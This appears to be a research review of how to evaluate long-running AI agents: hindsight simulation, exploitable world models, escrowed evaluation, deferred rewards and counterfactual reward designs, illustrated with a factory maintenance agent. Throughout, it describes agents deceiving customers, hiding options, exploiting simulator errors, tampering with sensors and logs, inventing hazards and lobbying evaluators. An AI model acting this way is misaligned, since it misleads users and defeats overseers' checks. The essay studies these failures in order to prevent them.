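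Training a shopping chatbot on immediate feedback made customers happier with the conversation but made their purchases worse. The chatbot, a Llama-2-7B model trained with PPO, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of its customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed. Training with partial hindsight instead gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18.

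DPO gave similar results, with true utility rising from −0.51 under immediate feedback to 0.18 under partial hindsight. The restaurant and course chatbots followed the same pattern.

Liang and colleagues also replaced the 70B world model with the chatbot's own 7B model. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, although the smaller model predicted outcomes less accurately. This supports the argument that a mediocre simulator can help if the agent can't influence it, at least on a task this simple.

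Partial hindsight can still reward an agent for hiding alternatives. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with RLHS mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and a check of that dishwasher alone would have shown that it met the requirement. Similarly, a simulated year under the factory agent's plan could look satisfactory even if a cheaper plan that the agent never mentioned would have worked just as well. The evaluator would need to see simulations of the alternatives too.

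### The human study

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Both were Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO, one using immediate feedback and the other using partial hindsight. Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, chose questions from a short menu, read replies the chatbot had generated beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The regret rate was based on whether buyers then kept or returned the product.

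| Measure | Ordinary feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants could barely tell the chatbots apart at first. After they learned the outcome, the average rating fell by more than a point for the chatbot trained on ordinary feedback and hardly changed for the RLHS chatbot. The differences between the chatbots in hindsight rating, true utility and regret were all highly significant. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS chatbot, but not significantly for the other.

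This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can remove one kind of deception, because real people made the choices and the product's actual features determined the result. It is weaker evidence about how people would behave with their own money, because the participants were given their requirements and half of them finished in under five minutes.

### Transfer to other tasks

Liang and colleagues tested whether the effects of training models only on shopping carried over to other tasks, using benchmarks for truthfulness and privacy. On TrustLLM, the average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after ordinary feedback and 0.50 after RLHS. The models refused to reveal private email addresses at rates of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.71 respectively.

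HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up information. On question answering, the original model's accuracy was 0.57, compared with 0.50 after ordinary feedback and 0.58 after RLHS. On dialogue, RLHS raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.62. These gains are modest, but the training data contained nothing about email addresses or dialogue accuracy, so the chatbot seems to have learned something broader than how to sell televisions honestly.

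### From a product table to a year of maintenance

The simulator in the shopping task has very little to predict, because whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the customer asks, and the answer is in a table. A simulator for the factory would have to predict how long a bearing will last under a new lubrication schedule, which no table shows. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture the causes in longer, multi-stage processes, and suggest simulations that adapt as the situation develops.

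Keeping the simulator independent is also harder in a factory. A shopping chatbot affects the outcome only through the customer's choice, so the simulator can run without anything the chatbot said. The maintenance agent changes the machines, so the simulator needs a record of what the agent did. If that record comes from the agent's reports, the agent can influence the simulated future by writing optimistic ones. The engineers could instead limit the record to a list of the parts fitted, the dates of the work and the readings from sensors the agent can't alter, though the agent would still choose which machines to inspect.

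*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) simulates consequences over a much longer period, but without this independence. Its simulator reads a user's question and the model's answer, then generates chains of events that might follow within days, months or years. It rates the likelihood and severity of each event, identifies the groups most affected, and writes feedback from their point of view. The model uses the feedback to revise its answer and is then trained with DPO to prefer the revised version.

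The revised answers beat those from other methods in most comparisons on existing safety benchmarks, and performance improved by over 20% on a new set of 100 questions about indirect harm. These tests show that thinking through consequences helps a model give safer answers, but they don't measure whether the predicted events would happen. Since the simulator reads the answer, an agent trained this way for long enough might also learn to write answers that make the simulator predict good outcomes.

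### How well models simulate the world

Simulation works best where the rules are clear. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a language model can simulate software tools, command lines and search engines with high fidelity, and uses it to train agents. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares two simulators of a software project and scores agents by features shipped minus bugs and some of the technical debt. An agent that planned with a simulator written as verified code scored 7.5, the same as one that planned with the real environment. An agent that followed a simple rule without a simulator scored 5.0. One that planned with a language model's predictions of each next state scored 0, although some of its failures occurred because the program couldn't read the model's replies.

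Other people's decisions make prediction much harder. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. The best model trained for the study predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it knew every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when it knew just one player's. In the phases where players interact most, it was right only 1.8% of the time, about the same as assuming that nobody else moves.

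The reason is visible in the formula that Ni and colleagues use for a prediction. If O is the outcome, H the history, A the agent's action and B the others' actions, then

P(O | H, A) = Σ P(B | H, A) × P(O | H, A, B), summed over every possible B.

A simulator may model perfectly how the world responds to everybody's actions, the second factor, and still fail because it can't predict what the others will do. In the factory, the result of a maintenance plan depends on how hard production managers run the machines and whether suppliers deliver on time. Larger models and longer histories helped little. The models also overestimated how often an agent's plans would succeed. The difference was smaller in the second test, on the prediction market Polymarket, where accuracy in predicting a price's direction over the next hour fell from 65.5% to 60.2%.

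A year-long simulation also has to base later predictions on its earlier ones. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), small errors therefore compound, and several remedies help but none removes the problem. A simulator with an independent 95% chance of getting each month right would get all twelve right only 54% of the time. One remedy is to correct the simulation periodically with real observations, but this requires some of the waiting that simulation was supposed to avoid.

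### How well models simulate people

In RLHS, a simulated person both makes the decision and gives the rating. Liang and colleagues checked the ratings by asking 30 people to compare the two stores in each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Agreement in all ten scenarios is encouraging but would not be surprising even if the true rate were 80%. The majority's choice is also easier to predict than one person's. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a model simulating individual buyers was right 61.6% of the time, and describes this as too low to replace human evaluation.

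Personal data improves such simulations less than one might expect. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and those of models built to imitate them. Specialised training may help more. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that its simulator of human behaviour beat earlier specialised models on 22 of 23 benchmarks, by an average of 14.5 points.

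Simulated users also tend to be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. The models were more cooperative than people, complained less about errors and gave higher ratings. GPT-5.1, for instance, overestimated people's overall rating by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

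Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, found a similar bias in decisions about spending real money. Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

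The simulation was nearly right for people who eventually bought, with an average error of 0.09. For people who didn't buy, it overstated their interest by 0.40. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. Telling the model it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error but mostly made it underestimate buyers' interest instead. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. An agent trained on these simulated decisions would therefore learn that pressure works better than it does.

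Few simulations of people cover several years. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ShiJianBench*, simulated investors who received AI advice between 2021 and 2026. The investors' returns came from real records of Chinese investment funds, so an adviser could change what an investor bought but not how the fund performed. This resembles the separation in RLHS. Gong and colleagues also ran each investor through the same market without an adviser to estimate what the advice had changed.

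The simulator was adjusted to match the behaviour of 7,199 real users, with a fifth of them kept aside for testing. It scored 0.884 on a measure that combines how much risk investors took, how they reacted to the market and how realistic their conversations were. The match is close for the group as a whole, but the simulator could still be wrong about many individuals.

Gong and colleagues' results support the case for judging outcomes. The language model with the highest overall score got 81 for the quality of its advice, while a simple set of personalised rules got 56. For investors' results, the rules scored slightly higher, at 64.9 against 64.1. An evaluator who rated only the advice would have thought the language model was far better. Gong and colleagues caution that the simulation can't replace a study of real investors.

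Two other papers suggest how such simulations go wrong over time. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) finds that models reproduce the direction of psychological changes better than their size. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) finds that adding statistics about real daily routines makes simulated activity more realistic on average but makes each simulated person's days too similar. A simulation of a factory panel might likewise show steady, average engineers and miss the member who loses patience after the third breakdown.

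Some effects of AI on people may also be missing from the data that simulators learn from. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that changes in users' thinking, development and emotions may not appear in a short interaction, so researchers need to measure them over long periods. Until they do, it will be hard to check whether a simulator predicts these changes correctly.

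### When an agent learns the simulator's mistakes

A simulator can be useful for training even if its predictions are inexact, as long as it ranks the options correctly. For example, a simulator that overestimates the life of every machine by three months can still show correctly which maintenance plan is better.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies these errors. It calls a simulator exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better in reality and the other is better in the simulation. It proves that if an agent can freely make small changes to its policy, every imperfect simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. Restricting the agent to policies that perform nearly as well as possible does not prevent this.

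Some of these mistakes may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates a safe horizon. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next step, and ε the largest loss from a wrong ranking that the designers will accept. No ranking error exceeds ε in both reality and the simulation as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

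H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With daily steps, an effective horizon of 30 days and a tolerance of 10% of the maximum total reward (ε = 3), the simulator's probabilities can be off by at most about 0.4 percentage points. For a horizon of 365 days and the same 10% tolerance (ε = 36.5), the limit falls to about 0.03 points. These limits are for a worst-case guarantee, so a less accurate simulator may still work well, but no simulator of people or markets described above comes close to this accuracy.

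Training makes the problem worse because it searches for policies that score well in the simulation, including those that score well only because the simulation is wrong. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that agents trained with a simulated user earned rising training reward but did worse when a different model played the user. Making the simulated user's replies more random produced agents that held up better. In the factory, an agent might discover that the simulator always predicts good results after an oil change, and order far more oil changes than the machines need. The engineer would see an excellent simulated year and approve. The agent would not need to deceive anyone, and hiding its reports from the simulator would not prevent this. The MONA paper raises a separate objection that feedback from outcomes can restore the incentive for multi-step reward hacking even if the simulation is accurate.

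*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training the simulator to resist exploitation by the agent that will learn from it. One part of the algorithm fits the simulator to all the real data collected so far, and another trains a policy to find the simulator mistake it can exploit most. The developers can then improve the simulator where it failed. To recognise the excess oil changes as a mistake, however, they would need to know what frequent oil changes do to real machines over a year. If their records don't already contain similar cases, they will have to try frequent oil changes on real machines and wait for the results.

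## The view that judgment should wait for real outcomes

Supporters of waiting want an agent's reward to depend on what actually happened, because a simulator's predictions can be wrong. For example, a simulator that overrates oil changes can give an agent a high score for extra oil changes that won't make a real bearing last longer. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that evaluators should judge a business plan by whether the business survives and medical advice by whether patients recover, because an outcome "cannot be flattered". Raters who lack expertise tend to reward fluency, confidence and length.

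Kazeev and Phan accept that agents can still game such an evaluation, but only by making the measurement differ from the outcome. The factory's agent can't use persuasion to make a bearing last another year, but it can move the sensor that monitors the bearing. Measurements are easier to protect than a rater's opinion because engineers can list and inspect the sensors, while nobody can list everything that might sway a panel.

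One way to narrow the gap is to fix the measure before the AI produces anything. Another is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they really believe. Suppose the agent thinks a pump has a 30% chance of failing this year, and its penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the result (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). An honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected penalty of

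0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21,

while a reassuring forecast of 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.25. The rule works only if the forecaster can't affect the result. An agent that maintains the pump could forecast a certain failure, neglect the pump until it fails, and pay no penalty at all.

Judging by outcomes also gives an agent a reason to lie for a good cause. A doctor who exaggerates how well a treatment works may get more patients to take it, and more of them may recover. Kazeev and Phan point out that a grade based only on the outcome would be the same for this "beneficial lie" as for competent honest advice, so training on such grades would teach an AI to deceive people for their own good. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on how the AI may pursue results, and no result can outweigh it. In the factory, an agent might invent a safety hazard to make the production manager stop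 an overworked machine. The machine would last longer, and the agent would score well unless someone also checked what it had told the manager.

### What escrowed evaluation involves

In an escrow, a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met. Escrowed evaluation extends this to the records, criteria and reward for an agent's work. The term is not an established one. It names a combination of known parts, including measures fixed in advance, tamper-evident logs and deferred pay. In the factory it would work like this:

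1. Before the term starts, the owner fixes the criteria, the settlement date and the rule for choosing evaluators.
2. During the term, records go as they arise to a custodian that neither the agent nor the company operating it can overrule.
3. The owner or developer withholds the reward, the payment or any wider permissions.
4. On the settlement date, the evaluators study the machines and the records before they see any account by the agent.
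5. The evaluators give their verdict, the custodian releases or returns what it holds, and the developer corrects any provisional rewards.

### Fixing the standard, the judges and the date

If the owner finishes the scorecard before the agent starts work, the agent can't influence what goes into it. The owner might decide in December that the panel will measure wear on forty named machines, count stoppages and add up repair costs, with a stated weight for each. An agent with low costs and worn machines then gains nothing by asking the finance manager what matters most.

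The agent can still optimize for the scorecard, and if the owner left out corrosion, nobody can correct the omission until the next term. Fixed criteria can also become unfair. If the plant switches to a product that runs the machines twice as hard, good maintenance may look like neglect. An outside body could have the power to amend the criteria, but the agent could then try to persuade that body. Choosing which outcome to measure is also a value judgment. Kazeev and Phan give the example of educational advice, which one could judge by later earnings, personal autonomy or civic cohesion.

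A rule for choosing evaluators protects better than a list of names. If the owner waits until the settlement date to draw three engineers by lot from outside the plant, the agent can't spend a year cultivating them. Keeping the evaluator's identity secret had a similar effect in the experiment on Chinese civil servants. But the agent can still write its records in a way that would impress almost any engineer.

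The judgment date must be late enough for the result to be final. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, show that even a tiny delay can matter a lot. They replayed fixed sequences of tool calls in which an agent asked a service to save a value, and the service acknowledged the request before carrying it out. The service finished at once in 50 of the 200 runs and took up to about a quarter of a second in the rest. Scoring each run at the acknowledgement gave 50 successes, while waiting for the service to finish gave 200, although the agent's actions were the same. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves, so these counts don't show how common the error is in real evaluations.

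They propose that evaluators declare success or failure only when no remaining event could change the answer, and otherwise report the case as unresolved. Evaluators don't always need to know every detail. Suppose the agent passes if no more than five of the forty machines have failed. If two have failed and another two are doubtful, it passes either way. If four have failed and three are doubtful, the evaluators should wait or leave the case open.

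The owner also has to decide which outcome to judge on that date. An inspection on 31 December can show whether a bearing is still turning, but not whether it will last another two years. An agent that knows the date may therefore do just enough to keep every machine running until then. Casheekar and Tangirala suggest an open-effects record, which lists unfinished operations and other effects that might still matter after the work stops. In the factory, this would include half-worn couplings and postponed repairs. The record would also help the owner judge the next term's agent, which inherits these machines and could otherwise be blamed for its predecessor's neglect.

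### Keeping the records

If every sensor reading, invoice and work order goes to the custodian within minutes, the agent can't improve its file by deleting last spring's vibration log. The custodian can make later changes detectable by storing a hash with each record. A hash is a short code computed from the record's contents, which here include the previous record's hash. Changing an old reading therefore changes its hash and every later one. This doesn't help if the company operating the agent holds the only copy, because it could alter the reading and recompute the hashes. The company may want to do so, since its fee depends on the same verdict.

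Preserving a record doesn't make it true. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, rank the evidence about an agent's action by who can vouch for it:

- Anyone can recompute the best evidence from public data.
- Next come records signed by the provider of the database or other service that the agent used.
- Records signed by the operator's own software rank lower, because they are only as trustworthy as the operator's signing key.
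- The claimant's own story ranks lowest.

Their system settles claims automatically only on the two strongest kinds of evidence and sends claims that rest on the operator's records to an arbitrator. By this standard, a supplier's delivery note for twelve bearings is better evidence than the agent's report that it fitted them, though the note doesn't prove that anybody did.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) applies a similar rule to a marketplace where AI agents sell advice. Each adviser's pay depends on evidence from outside its own report, such as hidden tests, later audits or the customer's acceptance of the work. However, the paper notes that the chosen action may determine which outcomes anyone observes. The factory's agent has this power whenever it decides which machines to inspect. The custodian preserves the readings it receives, even those from badly placed sensors, and has no results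 from inspections that never took place. Random visits by an outside engineer, who sends the results straight to the custodian, would partly address this weakness.

### Withholding the reward and reading the records

Withholding the reward until the evidence arrives stops the agent, or the company behind it, from profiting from a good first impression. The reward can be wider permissions instead of money. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models cases in which an agent's present behaviour affects how much control or deployment it gets later, and the value of that opportunity affects what it does now. If a good verdict lets an agent order parts without approval, the agent has a reason to earn one. But an agent that wants this freedom for some other purpose has the same reason to behave well only until the settlement date.

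A developer who can't leave a model untrained for a year may give provisional rewards and revise them later. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) uses a similar method to evaluate strategic plans whose results are late, incomplete or private. A program ranks the competing plans immediately, and the ranking is graded when the results are known. The factory's provisional scores could be graded the same way, and an engineer whose March scores proved inaccurate would then have less influence on the next ones.

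The order in which evaluators receive information also matters. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* proposes that the judge of a long-running agent should look at the state of the world rather than the agent's account of it. In the factory, the evaluators could examine the machines, read the records and write down a preliminary verdict, and only then let the agent explain an ambiguous alarm. If its explanation changed their minds, they would have to say why. The agent then couldn't shape their first impression of the evidence, but they could still learn what only it knows.

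It doesn't remove the agent's influence completely. The agent wrote many of the work orders, and a work order can contain an argument. Evaluators who work at the plant will have heard about the agent's letters even if they never read them, and their own standards may have changed during the wait.

The settlement also has to take place as announced. The essay *evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool* argues that an evaluation is much less useful without a commitment to run it, do it properly and act on the result. A plant that has come to depend on its agent may want to renew the contract whatever the panel finds. If the custodian controls the money, the plant at least can't use that fund to pay a bonus that goes against the verdict.

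### Two systems that hold payment until the work is checked

The nearest working proposals deal with payments between customers and agents that don't trust each other. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Agentic Risk Standard, published with open-source code. The customer and the agent's provider sign an agreement that states the task, the deadline, the acceptance criteria and the method of evaluation. Every later message includes a hash of that agreement, so neither side can change the terms unnoticed. The customer's fee goes into escrow. The provider then submits the work or a receipt for it, and the evaluator's verdict determines whether the fee goes to the provider or back to the customer.

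Holding back the fee isn't enough when an agent also handles the customer's money, for example to exchange currency. For these jobs, an underwriter can insure the customer for a premium. It can also require the provider to post collateral, which the provider loses if a covered failure occurs. Suppose a job involves $100 of the customer's money and has a 15% chance of losing all of it, and the provider posts $50. The underwriter would have to pay the other $50 after a failure, so a premium of 0.15 × $50 = $7.50 would just cover its expected loss.

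Hua and colleagues tested the insurance part in a simulation of 5,000 separate jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. Customers bought insurance when their rough estimate of the expected loss was higher than the premium. Providers agreed to post collateral 90% of the time if the amount was negligible, but only 10% of the time if it equalled the full sum at risk. If a provider refused, the customer went ahead uninsured half the time.

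With accurate risk estimates and premiums that just covered expected losses, customers chose insurance in 44.6% of jobs. Their average loss was 61% lower than in a market without an underwriter, but the underwriter finished 1,412 in the red because the premiums left no margin for bad luck. Adding 60% to the premiums left it with 9,431. Doubling the premiums reduced the insured share of jobs to 12.6%, and customers' losses were then only 24% lower than without an underwriter. Poor risk estimates did much more damage. An underwriter that recognised none of the risk attracted 82% of customers with its low premiums and finished 67,483 in the red.

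Hua and colleagues describe the simulation as minimal and didn't calibrate it to real failure rates. It helps show how premiums, collateral and demand affect each other, but it provides little evidence about delayed verdicts because the program revealed the true outcome after every job. Agents also couldn't influence the evaluator. Hua and colleagues regard estimating risk as the bottleneck, and they note that harms such as bias or loss of privacy have no agreed price.

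*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the evaluator less to decide at settlement. The agent must attach to each action a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is valid. A third party can host the Airlock, and both sides can verify which software it runs.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit up to €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. An AI model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels from photos and reviews, and both sides agree at signing to accept its ratings. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the model rates it 5. The agent asks again and gets the same recorded rating.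 It also tries to collect its €300 fee before the visa has arrived, and the Airlock blocks the payment. Once the agent can prove that the trip is booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

Fixing the rating procedure when the contract is signed stops the agent from finding a more lenient judge or asking the same one repeatedly until it happens to give a high rating. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold even if the agent is malicious, provided that the tools behave as described. The proof doesn't help if the contract omits something the family cares about. If a hotel's photos hide the building site next door, the model's rating of 8 out of 10 still counts as correct under the contract.

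Both systems suit work that ends in a clear event soon afterwards, such as a bank transfer, a booking or a visa. A year of maintenance leaves forty machines with different amounts of wear, and some of that wear is nobody's fault. To settle the fee automatically, the agreement would have to state in January how much wear to blame on the agent under every pattern of production. A human panel could decide this more sensibly in December, but the agent could again try to influence its judgment.

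Bindschaedler and colleagues place the same kind of limit on their own system, which compensates customers from a bond when an agent's permitted action goes wrong. In tests on a database, it cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with checking permissions and attempting local repairs. An ordinary escrow company using the same payout rule would have covered the same losses, so the blockchain they used matters only when the parties don't trust such a company. The system excludes any harm that the parties can't bound in advance, such as leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, and these exclusions cover much of what makes long-running agents worrying.

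### What waiting costs

Economists have worked out how long an employer should hold back pay when the results of someone's work take time to appear. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) weighs the better evidence from waiting against the cost of delaying pay to someone who would rather have the money now.

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose careful maintenance costs the agent's provider K more than neglect. The owner promises a bonus in month t if no bearing has seized by then, which happens with probability p after careful work and q after neglect. The provider discounts future money faster than the owner does, by a rate d. The bonus must be large enough that raising the chance of getting it from q to p is worth K to the provider. Its expected cost to the owner, in today's money, is then at least

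K × e^(dt) / (1 − q/p).

The denominator grows as the results of careful work and neglect diverge over time, while the numerator grows with the provider's impatience. The table is based on the machines having a 99% chance of getting through each month without a seizure after careful work, a 95% chance after neglect, and a d of 2% a month.

| Month of payment | p (careful) | q (neglect) | Expected cost of bonus |
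|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 74% | 5.1K |
| 12 | 89% | 54% | 3.3K |
| 27 | 76% | 25% | 2.6K |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | 3.6K |

A bonus in month 6 is expensive because a neglectful provider would probably get it too. A bonus in month 27 costs the least. After that, the evidence keeps improving, but not by enough to make up for the longer wait.

In the general model, if both sides care only about expected amounts of money, the best contract never needs more than two payment dates. One date is enough when the agent has poor alternatives. An agent with better alternatives may need an early payment to make the job worth taking and a later one based on better evidence. This resembles a provisional reward followed by a settlement, although the early payment is mainly meant to attract the agent.

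Early evidence can also mislead. An example in the 2019 working paper of *Only Time Will Tell* compares a short-sighted action that succeeds half the time in every period with a far-sighted one that starts badly and improves. With one choice of numbers, the far-sighted action succeeds only 10% of the time in the first period and doesn't pass 50% until the seventh. An early success is then a sign that the agent made the wrong choice. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp studied a similar conflict in banking in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2014), where an employee's success in winning business is visible at once but the care taken over it shows only gradually. They used this conflict to assess rules that force banks to defer bonuses and claw them back.

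The theory supports waiting under conditions that an AI agent might break. It assumes that the employer can commit to the contract and that the worker acts only once, at the start. It also relies on a complete history of signals, which never becomes less informative as new signals arrive. An agent that can delete vibration logs or move sensors during the wait can make the history less informative, and the best settlement date might then be much earlier. The economic case for settling late therefore depends on the custodian preventing such tampering.

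Better evidence may also cost money to collect. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example in which good work is worth 2 to an employer and costs the worker 1, while poor work is worth nothing and costs nothing. The employer can tell them apart only through an inspection that costs 1. Paying for the work and the inspection uses up the full 2, so the employer gains nothing. If the employer could trust the worker, good work would produce a surplus of 1. A plant that has to stop production and dismantle its pumps to measure wear may be in this position.

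### Promises to a model that may be retired

A company that supplies an agent can wait for its fee like any other business. A training reward is different because it works by updating the model or a successor, rather than being something the model keeps. If the developer has retired the model by the settlement date, the verdict can't change how that model behaved. The prospect of a verdict could have influenced the model earlier only if the model already cared about what happened after its retirement and expected someone to honour the arrangement. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents as they do on people, because the agents make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

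Retirement can also change the best settlement date. Suppose the owner has to pay in full on the agreed date, but the model values the payment only if it is still running, and it has about a 5% chance of being retired each month. The model then acts as if it were more impatient. In the bearing example, the best date moves from month 27 to about month 11, and the expected cost of the bonus rises from 2.6K to about 6K. A payment the model would value even after retirement, such as a donation to a cause it cares about, would avoid this extra cost.

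Such a promise is hard to enforce because an AI system is not a legal person and can't sign a contract. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests a way around this for AI systems that may have bad goals but aren't powerful enough to take over. The developer signs separate contracts with several people the AI trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay that person if the AI proves to have been safe and useful and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also promises the AI to spend the money as it asks. A court could make the developer pay, but the AI would have to rely on each person's honesty to have the money spent as promised.

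Readers suggested changes that bring the scheme closer to escrowed evaluation. Buck Shlegeris described a similar proposal, made with Julian Stastny and Olli Järviniemi, for a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. A reader called eggsyntax proposed that an escrow agent hold the money from the start. The trusted people would then judge only whether the AI had met the conditions, and could not keep the payment for themselves. The developer would have to provide the money up front, though an investment fund could hold it in the meantime.

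The AI also needs a reason to believe that the contract exists. Mikhail Samin, another reader, objected that a developer could fake everything the AI sees. Nardo had no complete answer but thought an agent with free access to the internet would be harder to fool, because the developer would have to fake too much. David Manheim replied that free access would also make the agent harder to monitor. The developer may therefore have to choose between a believable promise and close supervision.

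It is also unclear who would be owed the payment. Mitchell Porter thought the scheme needed an AI with a continuous identity and intentions over several years, and Nardo agreed that the models of mid-2025 lacked these. A promise to "the factory's agent" could apply to the original model, every copy of it, or whichever model runs the plant on the settlement date.

Paying early is more convincing to an AI that doubts it will be paid later, but the decision to pay has to rely on weaker evidence about what the AI did. A reader called Raemon wanted to pay AIs only after society could reliably detect dangerous ones, which might take much longer than any maintenance contract would last. Nardo agreed about large sums but favoured small, harmless payments earlier, such as giving $100 to a charity at a model's request, to show that people keep their word.

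Stephen Fowler objected to the whole approach. He argued that an AI gains another way to manipulate people if prominent researchers believe they owe it something, and that people who negotiate with AIs may reward the models that argue best for themselves. This is a serious problem for any scheme in which the same trusted people represent the AI and judge its work. The factory's owner could reduce this risk by letting the AI choose who receives the payment but not who sits on the panel.

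## The view that the verdict should be put beyond the agent's influence

An escrow is meant to keep the agent away from the panel and its records, but an agent that gets past the custodian still gains by doing so. Some researchers would instead change the agent's objective so that influencing the evaluator earns it nothing, even where it remains possible. In the earlier example of a 24-month term, the agent's rating was (24 − m)(1 + 0.1m), where m is the number of months spent shaping the panel, and the agent did best by spending seven. Suppose the developer computes the reward using the generosity the panel would have had if the agent had sent it only sensor logs. The second factor then stays at 1 whatever the agent writes, so the reward is 24 − m and the agent does best by spending all 24 months on maintenance.

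The argument gets stronger as agents become more capable. A barrier must close every route to the panel, and a penalty works only when somebody notices the offence. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways round most attempts to isolate or encrypt its reward. An agent that gains nothing from influencing the panel has no reason to try. This approach tries to remove only the credit for changes in the panel, so the agent's objective can still include distant results. MONA, by contrast, gives no credit for the extra years a well-kept bearing lasts unless the overseer foresees them.

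Causal influence diagrams show where to make the change. In the factory's diagram, one chain of arrows runs from a work order through the machines to the agent's reward, and another runs from a letter through the panel's opinions to the reward. Researchers have proposed four constructions that break the second chain and try to keep the first.

### What the panel would have decided

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their counterfactual method with an envelope that holds a reward function. If an agent has to maximise the function that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change the contents. If it has to maximise whatever function the envelope will hold in an hour, it can write its own. Under the counterfactual method, it has to maximise the function the envelope would have held in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. Writing its own function is then pointless, because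 what it writes is no evidence of what people would have written.

The method works as follows:

1. The designers fix a default policy, which the agent need not follow. In the factory, this could be to keep to the manufacturers' service schedules and send the panel sensor logs without comment.
2. For each environment μ that the agent might be in, it predicts the histories h that the default policy π would have produced, and the reward function R that people would have settled on after each: P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h).
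3. It weights the environments by how likely they are, given what it has really observed.
4. It chooses its real actions to score well by the resulting reward function.

In the usual diagram, one arrow runs from the agent's policy to its history, and another from that history to the reward function. In the counterfactual diagram, the reward function depends instead on the environment and an imagined history under the default policy. The agent's real history still affects its score under that reward function, but no longer affects which reward function is used.

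Armstrong and colleagues tested this in the small grid where an agent can ask its parents whether to be a banker or a doctor. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's standard was whatever she would say. The table compares it with an ordinary agent whose standard is the first answer it hears, or an even mixture if it asks nobody. Both agents' rewards are calculated by the mother's standard.

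| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

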